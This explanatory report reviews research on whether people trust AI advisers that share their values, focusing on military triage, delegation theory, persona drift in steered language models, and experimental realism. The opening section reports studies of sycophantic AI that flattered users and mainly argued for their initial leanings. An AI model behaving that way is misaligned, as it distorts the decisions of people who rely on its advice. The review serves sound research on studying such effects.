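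The best counter-evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which tested 1,500 participants in 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered people and offered more considerations for their initial leanings than against them. Yet on average its advice moved people away from those leanings, contrary to the vast majority of predictions in the paper's survey of experts. This may be because people already know the arguments for their own side, so the few opposing points influence them more. Participants also didn't prefer more sycophantic advice.

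The experiments' designs may explain part of the difference. The 2025 experiment instructed its AI to justify the user's conduct, while Conlon and Schwardmann describe their AI's sycophancy as typical of leading models. An adviser that mostly agrees may still help people reconsider if it mentions some reasons against their view. But moving away from an initial leaning isn't always an improvement, because the first choice may have been better.

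### When a less aligned adviser is the better choice

People often delegate to someone who knows more than they do but has different priorities. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) give the example of a client who uses a financial adviser despite disliking the fees. They argue that a rational person weighs an agent's alignment against its accuracy and its reach, the range of problems and options open to it.

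An adviser's accuracy can matter more than its alignment with the user. Suppose a medic doing triage can choose between two advisers. The first always shares her priorities in contested cases but is right in only 80% of cases that depend on medical facts. The second agrees with her in only 20% of contested cases but is right in 95% of factual ones. If 10 of 100 cases are contested, the first adviser makes an average of 82 decisions that she would endorse with full information, and the second makes 87.5. If 30 are contested, the first makes 86 and the second 72.5. If every mistake is equally serious, the two advisers are equally good when about 16 of 100 cases are contested. Participants in the triage experiments saw mostly contested cases, so they had little chance to learn how accurate an adviser was or to weigh accuracy against alignment.

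In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. Alice would lose $12.50 on average by opening it, so on her own she leaves it shut and gets nothing. Bob learns one amount that isn't in the box. If he used this information as Alice would, she would gain about $29 on average. But Bob values each gain or loss by the square root of its size, which shrinks the large loss relative to the smaller gains, so he sometimes opens the box when she wouldn't. Alice still gains about $23 on average by letting him decide.

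In the published example, Alice would lose about $27 on average by delegating to Bob once his $50 fee is included, although the paper concludes that she should still delegate. The scoring method counts a $450 avoided loss in Bob's favor when he leaves the worst box shut, but $50 of that loss is his own fee. Alice should delegate only if the fee is below about $23.

These examples assume the person knows roughly what kinds of decision the agent will face. Herrmann and colleagues also consider universal delegation, a willingness to hand over any decision. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, this requires near-perfect alignment. Once the person has learned the agent's beliefs and values, she must agree with its preference between any two options. If she disagreed about even one pair, she could face a choice between only those two, and the agent would pick the one she considered worse.

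It can make sense to delegate a narrow range of decisions to an adviser you disagree with. In another of the paper's examples, a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. Someone with no information of her own should let this forecaster decide whether to take any simple bet on rain. But if she heard the forecaster say 60%, she would know it was going to rain and would pay 90 cents for a bet that returned a dollar if it did, which the forecaster would refuse.

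DARPA's goal is for systems to make triage decisions without a person approving each one, which could involve either kind of delegation. If a system only ranks casualties by medical need, a commander can examine the range of its decisions beforehand, and its accuracy might compensate for some difference in priorities. If it must also handle situations that nobody listed in advance, the delegation is closer to universal and alignment matters more. An agent with more options may find better ones or do more damage.

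### Personalised triage and a medic's own bias

Cohn and colleagues propose decision-support systems that adapt to each user's profile. Such a system could learn a medic's prejudices along with her priorities, because a profile built from choices doesn't distinguish between them. Affiliation focus, one of the attributes McVay and colleagues measured, is an example. A medic who treats casualties from her own unit first may see this as loyalty, but it would be bias under a rule that treatment order should depend only on medical need.

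An aligned adviser could make such a bias worse in three ways. It could apply one medic's bias to many more casualties than she could treat herself. It could also remove a check on her decisions, since an adviser that shares her bias will rarely give her a reason to reconsider. Finally, it could exaggerate the bias. If the medic favours her own unit in 60% of comparable cases and the adviser always recommends her most likely choice, it will favour her unit every time. An adviser that instead recommended each option as often as she chooses it would favour her unit in 60% of those cases, preserving the bias without exaggerating it.

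Zipperling and colleagues compared participants' final decisions with the AI's recommendations, not with participants' first decisions, so their results don't show whether the gendered AI amplified anyone's bias. A triage experiment could test for amplification with pairs of casualties who have the same injuries but belong to different units. Researchers would record how strongly each medic favours her own unit without advice, randomly assign her an adviser that shares the bias or one that ignores affiliation, and then measure how much her favouritism changes.

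Such an experiment should also measure the effect on patients, who don't choose the adviser. Ernst, Gutmann and colleagues (2026), in *Smart but Not Moral?*, a research agenda without data of its own, suggest that people may follow a morally aligned system "despite imperfections". They also point out that one system can't be equally aligned with everyone its decisions affect, and that the decision-maker's values may matter most because that person can accept or override the advice. An adviser personalised to a medic could therefore earn her trust by giving advice that is unfair to some of her patients.

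## What control costs in realism

A researcher who fixes an adviser's choices in advance can say what caused a difference in trust, but such an adviser is unlike the AI systems people use. It can't answer questions, it never changes, and its mistakes harm no patients. Researchers can lift these restrictions one at a time, but each step closer to real use makes the result harder to explain.

### From a script to a deployed system

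The table orders advisers by how much the researcher fixes. Each row gives the change from the row above.

| Adviser | Control lost | Realism gained |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted choices | None, since the researcher sets every choice | None |
| Pre-written, checked replies | Tone and wording may differ along with the decision | The adviser gives reasons |
| Recorded decisions of a steered model | Some choices may miss the intended style | The decisions come from a working system |
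| Steered model in live conversation | Each participant reads different text, and the style may change on the way | People can question the adviser |
| Deployed system | The researcher no longer sets the style, version or interface | People meet the product as they would at work |

Smith and colleagues used a script, Park and colleagues used checked replies, and Cohn and colleagues used the recorded decisions of steered models. Recorded decisions look much like a script to participants, who still see a list of choices. But the result applies to decisions a working system can produce, and researchers lose little control because they can inspect and score the recordings before participants see them.

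Live conversation reduces researchers' control over the experiment because participants can influence the adviser. A medic who argues with a misaligned adviser may bring its advice closer to her own views, so its alignment with her depends partly on how she argues. If medics who argue a lot also tend to be less trusting, researchers can't easily separate the effect of alignment from the effect of temperament.

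A deployed system may also act on its own. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, points out that most research on trust deals with systems that recommend or inform. When an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge whether it should have acted at all and whether it did the job correctly. Medics who rate a list of past decisions don't face the first question.

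### Whether a steered model keeps its style in conversation

Most of the evidence on this comes from research on personas, the characters or roles a prompt assigns to a language model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

Newer models also drift from their personas. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Each model gradually lost the character and came to resemble itself with no persona. The character faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as a travel plan, than when they interviewed the character about itself. The dialogues fitted within the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in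 at once), so lost text doesn't explain the drift. Triage advice is practical help, so the faster rate is probably more relevant. However, these dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and few experiments would last that long.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter test, with 1,200 conversations of 28 turns and four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with moderate or severe symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who was telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, language models rated the symptoms the student showed. Repeating the full persona description during the conversation reduced the estimated rate of drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. A separate model that compared the student's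 recent behaviour with the target and wrote a specific correction reduced drift by 87%, though the researchers treat that result as exploratory. No method eliminated drift. Intervening only after signs of drift worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule, so experimenters can plan the interventions in advance.

If steered advisers drift towards the same default, two opposite advisers become more alike. For example, suppose two advisers each take their intended side 85% of the time at first, but later do so only 80% and 60% of the time. The contrast between them falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and researchers who rely on the original labels will underestimate the effect of alignment. Leins and colleagues add that a model's tendency to agree with its user may increase drift. In an alignment experiment, this would move the misaligned adviser towards the participant's view and leave the aligned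 one where it was.

A model's default persona can also shift during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes tests in which a model playing the user held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several topics. The researchers used the tested models' internal activity to measure how far those models moved from their usual assistant persona. The models stayed close to it in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. A baseline adviser may therefore behave consistently while a medic asks about tourniquets and become less predictable once she asks whether it is right to let someone die.

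None of these experiments tested triage choices, which may be more stable than speaking style. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered direct questions in character, even as the persona faded from their spontaneous behaviour. A forced choice between two casualties resembles a direct question. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that, in much longer dialogues, answers to personality questions also moved towards the models' default.

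They cut each dialogue off at ten points and put the same test questions to the model after each one. A builder could do this with triage probes to check whether the adviser makes the same choices after no conversation, ten turns and twenty. A safer option is to record the decisions beforehand and have the live model only discuss them. The choices then stay fixed while the medic can still ask questions, although researchers would need to check that the model doesn't contradict a recorded decision under pressure.

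### Simplified advisers

A simplification could produce an effect that wouldn't exist in real use, change the size of a real effect, or reverse its direction. Extreme prototypes mainly affect the size. The advisers that McVay and colleagues compared differed more than medics differ from one another, so two ordinary advisers would probably produce a smaller difference in trust. People may not notice small differences at all, and then the effect would disappear among ordinary products.

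Using only extreme advisers can also hide participants' preference for moderate ones. A medic who favours the larger number of survivors in 70% of cases may distrust an adviser that does so every time. Advisers with intermediate styles would show whether this happens. They might also be easier to keep stable in conversation, since mild personas had barely drifted in earlier work, which is why Leins and colleagues left them out.

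McVay and colleagues found that alignment correlated with trust about as strongly for several attributes as for one. This eases the concern about testing one attribute at a time, which is that a real adviser differs from its user in many ways and a match on one attribute could get lost among the others. But they chose the targets that were most and least aligned overall, so their results don't show how a medic would judge an adviser that shares her view of loyalty to the unit but rejects her view of saving the most lives.

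The effect of leaving out dialogue is harder to assess. A medic who can ask why an adviser passed over a casualty may find the answer reasonable and trust the adviser more, which would narrow the gap in trust between aligned and misaligned advisers. Estimates from Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations raise trust more when choices differ, but they are too imprecise to settle the matter. Dialogue could also widen the gap by exposing a disagreement about values that a list of choices left unclear. If the misaligned adviser argued better, medics could even trust it more than the aligned one, though persuasion rather than alignment would explain that result.

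### The AI label and real stakes

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) tested both the label and the stakes in two experiments with 5,639 participants. Participants could choose between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could instead delegate the choice without learning the outcome. The researchers randomly assigned each person either an AI or another participant as the delegate.

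The second experiment used samples from Germany and the United States that matched each country's population on age and gender. The American sample also matched on ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned people to make either a hypothetical decision or a real one, which they carried out for one person in ten. The table shows how many people delegated.

| Delegate | Hypothetical decision | Real decision |
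|---|---|---|
| AI | 25.92% | 29.74% |
| Another participant | 20.67% | 15.93% |
| Gap in favour of AI | 5.25 points | 13.81 points |

A purely hypothetical experiment would have got the direction of the gap right but underestimated its size by more than half. Hüholt and Szech describe delegation to AI as 40% less likely in hypothetical decisions, but that figure comes from the interaction, which combines the rise in delegation to AI with the fall in delegation to humans when decisions are real. Delegation to AI alone was about 13% lower in hypothetical decisions.

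The two versions also differed in how much effort delegating saved. In the hypothetical one, people who kept the decision never had to make it, so delegating saved no effort. In the real one, they had 20 seconds to make it. This difference may have raised delegation under real stakes, but it can't explain why delegation to humans fell.

The experiment doesn't test alignment, because participants knew nothing about either delegate's priorities, but it suggests one way real stakes could weaken the alignment effect. When an AI was available, participants rated AI's ability to make such decisions higher if the decision was real (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). With a human delegate, the rating of AI didn't change. Hüholt and Szech think people persuade themselves that the AI is capable so that they can pass on the responsibility. A medic who badly wants to avoid a decision may care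 less about whose priorities the adviser shares, or she may care more because someone's life depends on them. The size of the alignment effect under real stakes is therefore uncertain and could be close to zero.

Hiding the AI label could bias overall delegation in either direction. Hüholt and Szech's participants preferred the AI as a delegate, whereas Lee's seemed more willing to accept a human's selection than a machine's. The human delegates differed greatly, since Lee's was a colleague who had offered a selection and might feel slighted, while the one in the donation experiment was a stranger who would never find out. For alignment, the label matters if it changes the gap between like-minded and opposing advisers. Narayanan and colleagues found an effect of shared values in kidney allocation even though the advice came from an AI, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on hiding the machine,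 though its size may depend on it.

Ratings are a further departure from real use. Zana Buçinca and colleagues warned about this in 2020, before chatbots were common, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Researchers at the time often tested explanations with proxy tasks, such as asking people to predict what the AI would decide. Buçinca's team found that these results didn't predict results on real decision tasks. Even on the real tasks, people's ratings of trust and preference didn't predict their performance.

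USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found a similar gap in an aviation study. It recorded how long operators kept the automation on and whether they engaged it themselves or after a prompt. Neither their general trust in automation nor their trust at the time predicted how they used it (all p > .48). This result can't rule out a weak relationship between trust and use, but it is a reason not to treat the trust ratings from the triage experiments as predictions of what medics would do.

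### Who takes part, and for how long

Using laypeople seems to affect the level of trust or delegation more than comparisons. Hüholt and Szech's first experiment used mainly students at a German technical university. When choosing which charity would receive a donation, 17.73% of them delegated to the AI and 4.52% to a human, a gap of 13.2 percentage points. In the broader samples, with the same kind of real decision, both rates were more than 11 points higher, but the gap was almost the same at 13.8 points. The relative difference shrank, however, from nearly four times as many people choosing the AI to nearly twice as many.

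The triage results fit this pattern, since the link between alignment and trust was about as strong for military medics as for laypeople. Medics may still differ in ways those studies didn't test. They follow protocols and answer to superiors, and either could limit how far they act on a preference for a like-minded adviser.

The short session is a more serious problem, because trust changes as people learn what an adviser is like. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They divide the total effect of assistance at any given time into an immediate effect and a habituation effect. The immediate effect is the effect of getting assistance for the first time. The habituation effect is the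 difference between a person who has had assistance all along and one who is getting it for the first time.

The same division works for alignment. Suppose medics new to an adviser delegate to it 10 percentage points more often if it is aligned with them than if it is misaligned, and after two months of use the difference is 4 points. The immediate effect is then 10 points, the habituation effect is −6 and the total effect is 4. A single session measures roughly the immediate effect, but a hospital or an army would want to know the total effect.

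Habituation could also work in favour of alignment. Wang and Baiocchi consider people who come to accept advice automatically, people who tire of alerts and ignore them, and people who gradually learn when the algorithm is right. A medic may stop checking an adviser that usually agrees with her, which would increase the effect over time. If she learns instead that it often misjudges wounds, its priorities may stop influencing her. An effect could also appear late, because six decisions may be too few for her to recognise the adviser's style. The effect can therefore change in size over time, and possibly in direction.

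A slightly longer session wouldn't necessarily help. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) had people complete three kinds of task over ten rounds, deciding in each round whether to delegate to one of ten AI systems. Some of the systems were "lemons", the economists' term for products with hidden defects. Participants learned only a little. But the researchers had simulated a large market, in which experience with one system was little help in judging the next. A medic who used the same adviser for ten days might learn much faster.

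### What an artificial test can establish

Some of these departures from realism help when the question is whether an effect can occur at all. The simplest way to test DARPA's hypothesis is to remove everything else that might affect trust and make the difference in priorities as large as possible. If medics still showed no preference, there would be little reason to expect one between two products whose values are weak and similar. A preference would show that an adviser's choices alone can affect trust, even though the setting is unusual.

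Hüholt and Szech defend their decision to tell participants nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of people who had decided for themselves, so it would have decided much as a person would. Participants knew only the label, so the label must explain the gap. The researchers call the gap a lower bound, arguing that more information usually makes people more accepting of AI. That is less certain, since people might have delegated less if they had known that the AI merely imitated other participants.

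Realistic studies often leave it unclear what caused a result. In the USAARL study, a 10% increase in the use of automation was associated with a task score about one point higher. The automation may have helped, but the operators partly decided when to use it, so they may have switched it on when the task was already going well. Random assignment to different amounts of automation would distinguish these explanations but would remove the free choice that made the study realistic.

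The defence of artificial tests justifies using them to show that alignment can raise trust, but not to forecast how often medics would delegate in a field hospital. It also doesn't justify measuring a different behaviour from the one of interest, which was the problem with the proxy tasks that Buçinca's team examined.

### Designs that recover some realism

Researchers can make the situation more realistic while keeping the adviser fixed. One of DARPA's stated goals is to use virtual reality to reproduce the pressures under which people make high-stakes decisions, and to test delegation there. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) describes an experiment that combines immersion with close control. Participants wearing a headset saw a darkened landscape from a drone while an AI marked possible targets by changing the colour of a sight. The researchers set the AI to respond either at once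 with 78% accuracy or after roughly a second with 90% accuracy. But speed and accuracy changed together, so either could explain a difference in trust between the two settings.

Virtual reality has yet to produce clear evidence about alignment. Cohn and colleagues' dry run, which used both virtual reality and text, found no significant effect. The team then favoured simpler scenarios. McVay and colleagues' open-world exercise tested whether attributes predicted the medics' behaviour, not whether medics trusted an adviser. The British trials may add evidence, because Dstl measured medics' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality before showing them the AI's decisions.

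Mixed profiles would make the adviser more realistic without making it unpredictable. With two attributes, four advisers cover every combination of match and mismatch. With four attributes there are 16 combinations, but a balanced set of eight is enough to estimate how much each attribute matters if interactions among three or more attributes are negligible. Such an experiment could show whether a medic will tolerate an adviser that disagrees with her about loyalty if it agrees with her about saving lives.

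Researchers could also offer a pool of advisers, as Erlei and colleagues did, and let people make the decision themselves if they prefer. In their experiment, revealing each system's accuracy helped people avoid the bad ones but didn't change how often they delegated. Information about alignment might likewise affect which adviser medics choose without making them more willing to use one.

To find out which departure from reality matters, researchers can repeat an experiment with one feature made more realistic and randomly assign people to the old and new versions. Hüholt and Szech did this with stakes. This design needs many participants, because the difference between the alignment effects in two halves of a sample has four times the variance of a single estimate from the whole sample. A study that needs 64 medics to detect the effect would therefore need about 256 to detect a change as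 large as the effect, and about 1,024 to detect a change half that size. Few teams could recruit so many medics. A practical compromise is to test label, stakes and dialogue on large samples of laypeople, then check the most important results with a smaller group of experts.

Field trials come closest to real use, and they can still include random assignment. Smith and colleagues suggest military exercises and emergency medicine drills, along with longer studies that follow trust after an AI has made errors. Wang and Baiocchi propose a schedule that would suit such a trial, in which some people have assistance throughout, some never have it, and the rest start or stop at staggered, randomly assigned times. Researchers can then measure habituation by comparing people who have just started using assistance with people who have had it for weeks. They can also test whether people's own skills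 have changed by comparing those who have just lost assistance with those who never had it. The design assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, which is possible with a synthetic adviser.

The adviser can also run silently when medics don't see its advice, so that researchers know what it would have recommended and could calculate its alignment with each medic in both conditions. Chiatti and colleagues would add trust ratings to their delegation log at only a few checkpoints, to show where the ratings and the log differ without constantly interrupting the work.

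The Wisconsin trial of risk scores shows that a court will allow random assignment in real cases, but it involved a single judge, and an alignment trial needs many decision-makers with different priorities. Researchers can also give a medic a deliberately misaligned adviser when the casualties are simulated, but could hardly do so with real patients. A trial with real patients would probably have to compare an aligned adviser with one that follows standard protocol. The difference between those advisers would be smaller, so the trial would need to be larger.
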